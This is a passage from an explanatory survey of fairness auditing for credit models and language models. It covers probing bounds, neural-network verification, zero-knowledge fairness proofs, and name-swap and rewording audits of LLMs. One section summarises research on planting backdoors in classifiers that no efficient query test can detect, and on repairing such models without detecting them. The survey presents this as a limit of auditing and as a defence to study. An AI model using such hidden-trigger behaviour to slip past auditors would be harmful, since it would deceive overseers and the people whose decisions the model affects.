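over inputs x′ within r of x that receive the same decision. Baniecki and Biecek describe image classifiers whose explanation changes drastically after an alteration that people cannot see, while the prediction stays the same. Averaging the explanations from several methods gave more stable results. The access needed depends on the explanation method (queries for LIME and SHAP, gradients for gradient methods). The auditor can only try some of the nearby inputs, so the largest change found is a lower bound.

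A large change in the gradient score between nearby points does not prove unfairness. Suppose a lender ignores the first 10 thousand dollars of debt and deducts two points for every thousand above that. The gradient score for debt is 0 at 9.9 thousand dollars and −2 at 10.1 thousand, although the rule is reasonable and the lending score has no jump. A small change can also mislead. On the steep curve, the derivative with respect to s is only 0.007 at s = 0.1, so the sensitive attribute would appear to have a steady, negligible importance in a stability test with a radius of 0.1.

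An auditor can avoid choosing a radius by comparing the derivative with the effect of switching s from 0 to 1. If the two disagree as much as they do on the steep curve, the gradient score is useless as evidence for that person. The comparison takes one gradient and two queries. The auditor can also plot the output as s runs from 0 to 1, with the person's other features fixed, to see where the change happens. Unlike a partial dependence plot, this curve isn't averaged over people. If a system accepts only 0 and 1 for s, the auditor can't draw the curve but can still test the full switch. Both checks cover only the person's own values of the other features, and the switch may have a different effect at nearby values.

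### What random probes can rule out

A search that finds nothing may have started in the wrong place, so the auditor learns little from it. Random probes are worse at finding unfair inputs, but a clean result has a precise meaning. Suppose unfair inputs fill a share q of the neighbourhood around a person. If the auditor draws n inputs evenly from the neighbourhood and queries the model with both values of s at each, the chance that every probe misses the unfair inputs is

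(1 − q)ⁿ.

If unfair inputs fill 1% of the neighbourhood, the probability that 299 independent random probes all miss them is 0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495. So if none of the 299 probes finds an unfair input, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that unfair inputs fill less than 1% of the neighbourhood.

| Share of the neighbourhood that is unfair | Chance that 299 probes find an unfair input | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
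|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 2.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.0001% (one millionth) | 0.03% | about 3 million |

Themis's stopping rule works badly when no sampled input is unfair. Themis stops sampling when the estimated error, z√(p(1 − p)/r), falls below the user's limit, where p is the share of unfair inputs among r samples and z depends on the chosen confidence. If none of the samples is unfair, p and the estimated error are both 0, so Themis stops as soon as it reaches its minimum sample size. The earlier formula gives the correct bound in that case.

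With two features, a few hundred probes are plenty. For example, B2 has an income of 45 and a debt of 6, in thousands of dollars, and the neighbourhood includes every point within a total change of 2. In this neighbourhood, the lender's decision depends on the group only where income minus twice the debt is below 30, a corner that fills 1/24 of the area. With 71 random probes, there is a 95% chance that at least one lands in that corner.

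The same kind of corner is much harder to hit with more features. A region a quarter as wide as the neighbourhood in each of ten features fills (1/4)¹⁰, or about one millionth, of the neighbourhood, so 299 probes would hit it with a probability of about 0.0003. Three million probes per person are feasible for a fast model, but not for one with paid or limited queries.

The 95% confidence applies to one person at a time. To cover all 738 people in an audit sample together, the auditor can divide the 5% risk among them, which raises the number of clean probes needed per person from 299 to 956. The increase is modest because the number of probes per person grows only with the logarithm of the number of people.

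A small part of a neighbourhood's volume can contain many people. Applicants often report incomes in round thousands, but inputs with such incomes fill almost none of the volume. Evenly spread probes would miss any difference in how the model treats round incomes, so the auditor should also draw some probes from realistic changes, such as typical rounding and typing errors.

### Behaviour that no efficient query test can find

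Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some hidden behaviour is out of reach of every practical query test. Their theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption on which much of modern cryptography rests. For any classifier, there is then a second classifier with two properties:

1. Someone with a secret key can change its answer on any input by altering the input slightly.
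2. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that queries both classifiers can find even one input on which they differ.

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Switching, matching, searching and random probing cannot detect such a classifier, even with the original available for comparison. The inputs on which the two classifiers differ must also make up a vanishingly small share of the space, since random probes would otherwise find them. The second classifier has practically the same accuracy and group metrics as the first, but it is still unfair if only favoured applicants benefit from the key.

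A second theorem covers auditors who have the full model and its training data. For models trained with the random Fourier features method, even these auditors have no efficient algorithm that can distinguish a clean model from an altered one, if the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard to solve. In this construction, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could supply those numbers and require proof that the training ran correctly. This works when the company only provides computing power, but it is much harder when the company also designs the training.

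Both theorems concern deliberately altered models. They are not evidence that lenders do this, and the tests remain useful for ordinary models, where they routinely find unfair inputs.

### Repair without detection

A model's user may be able to remove such behaviour without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their method works out the answer for an input by querying the model at random other points, where hidden behaviour is very unlikely, and never relies on the model's answer at the input itself.

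The lender's score shows how this works for a linear rule. A straight line from B2's data passes through an income of 55 with a debt of 8, then an income of 65 with a debt of 10. A member of group B scores 39 and 45 at those points. Continuing the line back to B2 gives 2 · 39 − 45 = 33, which is B2's correct score whatever the model returns at B2's own data. The full method chooses the two points at random, each equally likely to fall anywhere in the space. It repeats the calculation several times and takes the median, so a few bad answers have no effect. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of features.

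Querying the model close to the person would not be enough. *Randomised smoothing*, a common defence against adversarial examples, combines the model's answers at points around the input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this defence fails if the hidden behaviour covers the whole area around that person.

The method relies on strong assumptions about the world, though not about the model. The true outcomes must be close to a known kind of function, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree, and the version for linear functions assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a known region. Extrapolation also magnifies errors. If each of the two scores could be wrong by 1 point, B2's result could be wrong by 3. For linear functions with n features, the repaired answers are guaranteed to be within δ of the linear function everywhere if the model is within δ/(20n)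 of it on most inputs. With ten features, guaranteeing repaired scores within 2 points requires a model within 0.01 points on most inputs. A second version magnifies errors less if the noise in the true outcomes is harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

Even a perfect repair would leave some unfairness in place. The lender's rule gives group A 6 extra points at every input, so extrapolating within each group reproduces them exactly. The repair removes isolated exceptions to a model's general rule, so the auditor must still test whether the rule itself is fair. In the lender's case, the attribute switch is enough for that test.

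## Proofs of fairness for every input in a region

An unfair input may lie between the ones an auditor tests, however many there are. A *certificate* is a proof that a property, such as fairness, holds for every input in a stated region. Programs called *verifiers* look for such proofs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that, in practice, a verifier searches the region for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. The property is false if the verifier finds one and true if it shows that none exists.

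*Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) distinguishes two properties of a verifier. A verifier is *sound* if every model it certifies is fair, and *complete* if it always ends with either a proof or a genuine counterexample. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed, so they sometimes answer "undecided". A sound verifier still has an advantage over testing with queries, because it cannot certify a region that contains a planted exception, even one that no efficient query test would find. It either finds the exception or answers "undecided".

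### Bounding a score over a region

Suppose a lender's model uses one ordinary feature x, between 0 and 1, and the sensitive attribute s:

score(x, s) = 2 · max(0, x − 0.3) + 0.1 · s − 0.5 · max(0, s − x)

The model approves anyone who scores above 0.25. The two max terms work like ReLU units, so this is a very small neural network. An applicant at x = 0.6 scores 0.6 with s = 0 and 0.5 with s = 1. The model approves both, so a pointwise audit finds nothing wrong.

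To cover everyone within 0.05 of this applicant, the verifier replaces x with the range from 0.55 to 0.65 and computes the range of each part of the formula in turn.

| Quantity | Range for s = 0 | Range for s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| max(0, x − 0.3) | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| max(0, s − x) | 0 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| Score | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.375 to 0.625 |

The lowest score for s = 1 combines the smallest value of the first unit with the largest value of the second, which gives 2 · 0.25 + 0.1 − 0.5 · 0.45 = 0.375. Both score ranges lie above 0.25, so the model approves everyone in the neighbourhood, whatever their group. This technique, called *bound propagation*, covers infinitely many inputs here with a few lines of arithmetic. In a larger network, it uses the ranges for one layer to compute the ranges for the next.

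Within 0.15 of the applicant, x runs from 0.45 to 0.75. The scores run from 0.3 to 0.9 for s = 0 and from 0.125 to 0.875 for s = 1. The second range contains the cut-off, so the bounds can't settle whether the model treats the two people equally, and the verifier has to look for a counterexample. One is at x = 0.45, where the person with s = 0 scores 0.3 and gets the loan, while the person with s = 1 scores 0.125 and does not. The model approves people with s = 0 when x is above 0.425 and people with s = 1 only when x is above 0.5, so the decisions differ exactly when x is above 0.425 and at most 0.5. Around x = 0.6, a verifier can prove equal treatment for any radius below 0.1, but equal treatment fails for a radius of 0.1 or more.

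### When the bounds are too loose

Bounds can also fail to prove a property that is true. Suppose the auditor wants to show that two people with the same x, one from each group, never have scores more than 0.2 apart when x is within 0.05 of 0.6. The ranges in the table allow a score of 0.7 for s = 0 and 0.375 for s = 1, a difference of 0.325. But the first score requires x = 0.65 and the second x = 0.55. When x is the same for both people, their scores differ by 0.4 − 0.5x, which is at most 0.125 in this neighbourhood.

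A verifier can avoid the problem by carrying x through the calculation as a symbol, or by bounding the difference between the two runs directly. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that the second approach significantly improves performance on a related property. A verifier can also cut the region into pieces. With ten equal pieces, the separate ranges limit the difference to 0.145, which is enough for the auditor's purpose.

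The same looseness arises between the units of a single network. In an example from *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, two hidden units each range from 0 to 14, and the output is 1 minus a tenth of their sum. Using only these ranges gives a lowest output of −1.8, but no input brings both units to 14 at once, and the true minimum is −0.6. Bounds that keep the inputs as symbols give −0.96.

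### Solving the problem exactly

An exact method makes no approximation of the ReLU units. Suppose a unit computes h = max(0, z), and z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The verifier describes the unit with a variable b that is either 0 or 1 and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · b, h ≤ z − l · (1 − b)

These constraints force h to equal z if b = 1 and 0 if b = 0. The verifier writes out two copies of the network, one for each person, and requires their inputs to be similar. An optimisation solver then finds the largest difference between the outputs. Problems of this form are called *mixed-integer linear programs*.

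The proof is difficult because n units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general. Bound propagation reduces the number of cases by showing in advance that some units are always on or always off. In the worked example at radius 0.15, x − 0.3 is always positive, and s − x has a fixed sign for each value of s, so no case distinctions remain.

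*Fairify* uses this idea on real networks. It divides the input space into pieces, deletes the units that never switch on within each piece, and passes the smaller network to a general-purpose solver. Without these steps, the same solver reached an answer for only one of 25 networks, even with a limit of 30 hours.

*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* handles units with curved outputs by enclosing each curve between straight segments. It then bounds the largest change in output between any two people within a given distance of each other, anywhere in the input space. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns a valid but looser upper limit.

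*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) avoids solving the problem exactly. Its verifier propagates bounds for both groups side by side and splits only the pieces of the input space that it can't yet settle. It adds up the pieces where switching the sensitive attribute never changes the decision, and reports their share of all possible inputs. A verifier built to prove that a model gives one decision throughout a region is a poor substitute, because a fair lender approves some people and rejects others.

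### How much the verifiers decide

The most recent results in the table below come from *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), a general verification tool that now also checks fairness. The first three rows cover cases where only the sensitive attribute changes.

| Source | Models | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and colleagues | 24 linear and kernel models | 0.1 seconds to 78 minutes per model | 10 fair, 10 unfair, 4 undecided |
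| *Fairify* | 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons | limit of 30 minutes, then 60 for the six left over | 22 unfair, 3 undecided |
| Kim and colleagues | 32 networks with 9 to 10,000 hidden neurons | 0.01 seconds to 8 minutes per network | all 32 unfair somewhere, 19% to 99.8% of inputs proved fair |
| *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* | networks with up to 4,096 hidden neurons | limit of 3 minutes | an upper limit on the change in output |
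| Tumlin and colleagues | 2 networks with 24 and 50 hidden neurons | 0.7 to 99 seconds per person | 22% to 89% of people certified, depending on the radius |

The four undecided cases from John and colleagues were all kernel models, which score a person by similarity to the training examples. These four used polynomial scores, for which the method is incomplete. On the German credit data, they also ran the random testing tool Themis with 50,000 samples. Themis found no counterexamples in any of six models, although the verifier had produced genuine ones for two of them. In another comparison, they hid the sensitive attribute during training by setting it to 0 for everyone. All four linear models were then provably fair, but two of four kernel models of another type still changed some decisions when the attribute changed. Moving the attribute away from 0 makes a person less similar to every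 training example, so a kernel model can react to a feature that never varied in training.

*Fairify*'s 22 verdicts of "unfair" don't show how common unfair treatment is, because one counterexample anywhere in the input space is enough for that verdict. For the networks trained on the Adult data, the tool settled less than 5% of the pieces of the input space in half an hour.

Kim and colleagues report the share of inputs their verifier settled, which is more informative. It settled every possible input for the largest network, which predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data, in 101 seconds. For a network with 200 hidden neurons trained on the Adult data, it took 8 minutes and left 75% of inputs undecided. COMPAS has six features and Adult has 13, so the number of features probably matters at least as much as the size of the network.

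These shares, like the scores from Themis, count every possible input equally, so they can differ a lot from the share of real applicants whom the model treats fairly. Kim and colleagues note that the calculation can use a realistic distribution of people instead, but someone has to supply that distribution.

For tree ensembles, Zhao and colleagues likewise estimate the share of inputs that violate fairness and describe where those inputs lie. They first adapted the approach behind FairQuant to trees, but found that it gave only lower bounds and became slow on larger problems. Their own method also found unfair inputs much more effectively than existing testing tools.

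Tumlin and colleagues measured how the share of certified people depends on the radius. They used the Adult data and two networks, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and one with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. At radius 0 only the sensitive attribute changes.

| Radius | Certified, 24 neurons | Time per person | Certified, 50 neurons | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0.8 s | 87% | 0.7 s |
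| 0.01 | 87% | 0.9 s | 86% | 2.6 s |
| 0.03 | 81% | 1.4 s | 82% | 10 s |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.2 s | 71% | 22 s |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.5 s | 27% | 99 s |

A figure of 89% or 22% therefore means little without the radius. Some of the fall also occurs without unequal treatment of the groups. Above radius 0, the test requires the same decision across the whole neighbourhood, so people near the cut-off fail even if the model ignores s.

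### Certificates for explanations

Bound propagation can also give guarantees about explanations. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) propagate ranges forwards through a network to bound the values of its units, then backwards to bound its gradient. This gives an upper limit on how much a gradient-based explanation can change when the input or the network's weights change by a limited amount. They also used the limit in training. Of the methods they compared, theirs was the only one that produced networks with such certificates on all six datasets.

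The worked score shows how useful such a certificate is to a fairness auditor. Its derivative with respect to s is 0.1 when s is below x and −0.4 when s is above x. If an applicant has x = 0.6 and s = 0, and both values can move by up to 0.15, s always stays below x. The derivative is therefore exactly 0.1 everywhere in the region, and the explanation is provably as stable as it could be. An auditor would conclude that belonging to group s = 1 slightly helps.

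In fact, switching s from 0 to 1 lowers this applicant's score from 0.6 to 0.5, and at x = 0.45 it turns an approval into a rejection. The certificate proves that the explanation is stable, but the explanation has the wrong sign. If the region includes every value of s from 0 to 1, the derivative ranges from −0.4 to 0.1, so the explanation no longer gives false reassurance. A certified explanation is useful evidence about a sensitive attribute only if its region covers the whole switch from 0 to 1.

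### Proving fairness without showing the model

All these verifiers need the model's weights, which companies usually want to keep secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to prove to an auditor that its model meets a fairness criterion without revealing the weights.

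Typically, the company publishes a *commitment*, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then runs a certification algorithm and generates a proof that the algorithm, applied to the committed weights, produced a certificate. Anyone can check this proof. Each step of the algorithm has to be translated into a form that the cryptography can handle, which would take a great deal of computation for an ordinary verifier. In *FairProof*, Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) therefore designed a certification algorithm for fully connected networks to suit such proofs. They built the system and found it practical.

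*FairZK* (2025) handles much larger models, producing a proof for one with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It computes a fairness bound from the weights and some summary information about the inputs, so the proof doesn't have to run the model on data. One of the quantities it proves is a matrix's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

A lender could also use spectral norms to prove a bound on its model's smoothness without revealing any weights. For a ReLU network and ordinary straight-line distance, the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 2, the constant is at most 12. An audited gap of 0.02 then guarantees a gap of at most 0.02 + 2 · 12 · 0.01 = 0.26 within a radius of 0.01. This guarantee is valid but weak, and the product tends to grow quickly as layers are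 added.

Secrecy also makes it harder to notice a badly chosen region. The lender in the worked example could truthfully prove equal treatment within 0.05 of x = 0.6, and the public would learn nothing about x = 0.45. The regulator should therefore choose the region, the distance and the tolerance. Somebody other than the company should also check any summary information about applicants that the proof relies on.

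### Whether the certified model is the one in use

A certificate covers a particular function, so a small change outside the model's weights can invalidate it. Suppose the lender raises its cut-off from 0.25 to 0.4 without changing the weights. At x = 0.55, the person with s = 0 scores 0.5 and still gets the loan, but the person with s = 1 scores 0.375 and is now refused, so the certificate for radius 0.05 no longer holds.

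Rounding the weights is less of a problem in this example. The lowest score in the certified neighbourhood is 0.375, well above the cut-off of 0.25. The weight of 2 on the first unit could fall to just above 1.5 without anyone in the neighbourhood losing approval. NNV3 can check this kind of tolerance for general networks by treating the weights as ranges, and Tumlin and colleagues used it to model the rounding errors of compressed networks. But it doesn't yet model the fixed-point arithmetic that compressed networks often use when they run.

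Sometimes the verifier changes the model. When *Fairify* can't settle a piece of the input region within its time limit, it also removes units that were never active in a simulation of 1,000 inputs. Some of those units might be active for other inputs, so a proof about the reduced network doesn't carry over to the original. The paper suggests that the developer deploy the reduced network instead, which is reasonable if the developer actually does it, and found no loss of accuracy from doing so.

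A commitment can link the certificate to the company's everyday decisions if the company also proves that the committed weights produced each one. *FairZK* avoids these proofs of individual model runs because it identifies them as the main obstacle to efficiency. Without them, an auditor needs another way to confirm that the certified version is the one in use, such as comparing its answers with real decisions.

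### What certifiable models cost

Most of the networks above failed somewhere, so a lender that wants a certificate will usually have to change its model. *Provable Fairness Repair* does this after training. It first adjusts the network to narrow the ranges for its hidden units around 100 chosen people. It then makes the smallest change to the final layer that provably keeps each person's whole neighbourhood on one side of the cut-off. This took 18 seconds on average.

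For these 100 people, the share with any unfair case in the neighbourhood fell from 9.2% on average to a proven zero. Across the full datasets, the share of people with an unfair counterpart fell from 10.6% to 0.4%, but that improvement was measured, not proven. Accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points on average, with losses ranging from 0.2 points for age in the bank marketing data to 3.6 points for age in COMPAS.

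Training for fairness from the start can give stronger guarantees but takes much longer. *Individual Fairness Guarantees* solves an optimisation problem for every training example. For a network with 100 hidden neurons trained this way on the Adult data, the output provably changes by at most 0.0007 between similar people. The limit was 0.042 for the same network trained with the method of Yurochkin and colleagues, which searches for unfair cases by following gradients. The stricter training took nine hours. It took almost six hours on a smaller network with two layers of 16 neurons, compared with 20 seconds for the gradient method.

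*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts from an untrained network that is provably fair and preserves that property throughout training. Its finished models were provably fair over the whole input space on every dataset tested. Balanced accuracy improved slightly, but ordinary accuracy was clearly highest for networks that never received the sensitive features.

A certificate also needs an accuracy figure, since a model that gives everyone the same answer is trivially fair. One of the kernel models that John and colleagues proved fair was right for every training example but only 56% of new ones.

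Model size limits lenders less than other users. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verification remains difficult beyond a few million neurons, far more than the credit models above contain. For networks too large to verify, NNV3 offers a probabilistic mode based on sampling. In one test on an image model, it used 9,230 sampled inputs per property. With 99.9% confidence, a new input drawn in the same way has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the computed range. Up to one input in a thousand may still fall outside it, so the result is closer to extensive random testing than to a certificate. NNV3 also doesn't yet handle attention layers, which most language models use.

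## Language models: fairness across rewordings and contexts

The verifiers that prove fairness for credit models can't handle most language models, so auditors have to test these models instead. A language model's input is a *prompt*, the whole text that a user or company sends it, which has no fixed list of numerical features.

### What counts as a nearby prompt

Suppose a lender replaces its formula with a language model and sends it B3's details in a sentence, followed by a request to approve or reject. That prompt is one data point, and its neighbourhood includes prompts with a reworded request, an added paragraph about the bank, a different name for the applicant, or the debt listed before the income. None of these changes would alter the income or debt that a tabular model receives.

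No numerical distance can determine which prompts count as similar. Inserting "not" into a sentence about past repayments changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can replace half the words and keep the facts. Even a careful paraphrase is risky, because small changes to a medical case can shift its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable, as Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?*.

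Researchers therefore define the neighbourhood by a procedure for generating variants instead of a radius. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) divides each benchmark prompt into a header, instructions, a task and a footer. Three versions each of the header, instructions and footer, in two possible orders, give 3 · 3 · 3 · 2 = 54 versions of each prompt. The task keeps its original text because paraphrasing it with a language model could introduce that model's biases.

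A language model can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. The output f(x, s) is then the probability of a favourable answer, which an auditor estimates by repeating the prompt. Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls the model's randomness, to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it.

### The name-swap check

The usual audit uses a fixed list of prompts, paired so that the two differ only in a name or a group word, and reports the difference in favourable answers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, and the same prompt always asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

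Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named one in 443, so its acceptance rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for White-named candidates. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-named candidates and four showed no clear gap.

The largest reversed gap was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. This model gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. About 2,180 of these pairs favoured the Black-named candidate and 1,460 the White-named one, so most of the differences cancelled out in the reported gap. The audit also tested only one wording and told the models little about the job beyond the employer, title and location.

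### Realistic details in hiring prompts

A model can pass a name-swap check and still favour a group when the prompt is more like one an employer would write. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) varied the names and pronouns on real résumés for IT jobs to suggest a Black or White man or woman. A simple prompt asked whether to interview the candidate. A realistic prompt added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture taken from its careers page. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

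The table shows how much more often each model chose Black candidates than White ones, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means the model favoured White candidates. The last column shows the effect of editing the model's internals, which requires access to its weights.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and internal edit |
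|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | not tested |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | not tested |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

Each instruction had only about 220 to 240 pairs, so a gap of a point or two may be due to chance, but the larger gaps are not. The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description left the gaps at a similar size.

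The instructions against bias were unreliable. With Meta's details, Mistral's gap ranged from 4.1 to 14.9 points depending on the instruction. A plain reminder that discrimination is illegal produced GPT-4o's smallest gap, 1.3 points, but Claude 4 Sonnet's largest, 11.3. Two of the four instructions explicitly ruled out favouring any group in either direction.

Other changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. When three commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, their average gaps fell to between 0 and 4 points. A further instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates raised the gaps to between about 5 and 8 points.

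Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, and found no mention of race or sex in the model's written reasoning. In one case, the model accepted a Black woman for her technical background and leadership, and rejected a White man with the same résumé for its outdated format and his government experience. An auditor who read only these explanations would have found nothing wrong, as would one who relied on the importance scores that ranked sex last.

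Removing names would not have solved the problem either. When the researchers added an alumni group from a historically Black or a mostly White university to anonymous résumés, the average gaps reached 7.6 points in favour of the historically Black universities. A university may signal more than race, but an edit that targeted only race and sex greatly reduced these gaps.

### Editing the model instead of the prompt

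The edit changes the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every word or part of a word. Karvonen and Marks ran the models on separate, artificial prompts about people of each group and averaged the activations by group. After rescaling, the difference between the averages gives a direction u that represents race, and the same steps give another for sex. During a hiring decision, the edit moves every activation v along u until its component in that direction equals b, the midpoint between the two groups:

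v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the component of v along u. With u = (0.6, 0.8), b = 4 and v = (5, 5), the component is 7, and the edit moves v to (3.2, 2.6), whose component along u is 4. Candidates from both groups end up with the same component, so later calculations can't distinguish the groups by it.

This worked much better than the instructions. The average gap stayed below 2.5 points in every setting tested, even though the directions came from artificial prompts rather than résumés. Some individual combinations had larger gaps. With one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B chose women 5.4 points more often than men, and with another it favoured the mostly White universities by 4.5 points.

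The edit lowered two models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at most half a point, and the two Gemma-3 models' scores by 1.1 and 3.7 points. It can also change how strict a model is. With Meta's details, the edit raised Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate from 53.5% to 67%. An employer that uses a commercial model through its provider's interface can't make the edit. The tests covered only a few companies, so they don't show how the edited models behave with other employers' text.

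### Rewording a benchmark

Wording also changes scores on standard bias benchmarks. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked language models about each statement in a set, using five equivalent questions. In 17.1% of 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the answer changed at least once. Some of these changes would have happened without rewording, so the researchers compared three different wordings with three identical prompts on a smaller set. The different wordings changed 10.5% of the answers, compared with 6.3% for the identical prompts. Across the five wordings, a single model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points.

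Rewording can change which model looks least biased. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a question-answering benchmark for Bangladesh, GPT-4.1-mini's bias score on English questions ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models with one wording and the most biased with another, though some of its runs used different software. The direction of bias stayed the same throughout. The paper recommends comparing scores only under the same prompt, which makes a ranking consistent but doesn't show whether it would hold under other prompts.

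A model can also look fair because it avoids taking a position. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked models to rate places on subjective qualities such as the intelligence of their people. GPT-6 Luna had a bias score near zero because it rated almost every place close to 5 out of 10. When the researchers reversed the rating scale, its refusals to rate intelligence rose from 10% to 61%.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels as signals of group membership, and found that different signals for the same group led to different conclusions about bias. The result of a name-swap check may therefore not hold for an applicant whose dialect reveals the same group.

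### How much of a change is noise

Switching the group in a text also changes its wording, so some of the effect may be ordinary sensitivity to wording. When Yang and colleagues switched the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the sex unchanged, it changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference between these rates could be due to chance.

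One proposed method compares every group switch with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text. Matching the share matters because larger edits change more answers. On one question, whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of the answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. With matched paraphrases, only 5 of 120 tests on an earlier medical benchmark found a significant effect, all for more colourful language and none for the patient's sex.

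The comparison can still detect real bias. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen models whether a biography described a professor or a nurse, changing it from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce a 50% probability to 38%. The models were usually so certain that this shift rarely changed their answer, so counting changed answers would have shown almost no bias.

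If a paraphrase changes as many answers as switching the patient's sex does, the model may not disadvantage either sex, but it isn't fair to the individual patient. At a prompt where switching the sex changes the treatment, the gap g(x) is large even if other edits would also have changed the treatment. The paraphrase baseline helps an auditor tell a preference for one group from arbitrary treatment of everybody. It can also hide a preference, because paraphrases that accidentally alter the meaning raise the baseline that a group effect has to exceed.

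Some published figures would be easier to interpret if they came with the share of answers that a neutral addition changes. For example, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added demographic descriptions to 150 medical exam questions and tested six models on them. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), these additions changed 20.3% of the answers.

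### Audits from 2026 in medicine, hiring and lending

Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, on descriptions of patients in pain. They varied race and sex through explicit labels or names. None of 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Six differences remained significant after a weaker correction within a single configuration, and all of them favoured Black patients.

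They also measured each model's *noise floor*, which is how often its answer changes when the prompt stays the same. The table shows how often four open models changed their decision on whether to recommend a strong opioid. In both columns, the two answers came from different random seeds, and the prompts stated race and sex explicitly.

| Model | Same patient | Different race or sex |
|---|---|---|
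| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% |

Changing the patient's identity therefore had little effect beyond the noise. Other clinical decisions are also unstable. *Instability Floors* (2026) measured how often a clinical AI agent changed its action when the prompt stayed the same. For one agent, Young and Matthews report a rate of 2.2% for decisions about moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled substances.

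The choice of model mattered far more to patients. Depending on the configuration, the same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, although differences in software and prompt format may account for part of that range. The opioid results are also less certain than those for pain ratings. The first study had only six cases and could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between groups.

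In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates side by side. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In the hiring rankings, the researchers could rule out a penalty for Black candidates of more than 0.052 positions, but the lending and triage rankings were too imprecise for a similar conclusion.

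The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. The first candidate on the list gained 0.11 positions. Measured in standard deviations, this was about twice the largest demographic effect on the rankings, though the difference could be due to chance. An employer that lists candidates alphabetically could therefore consistently disadvantage some of them.

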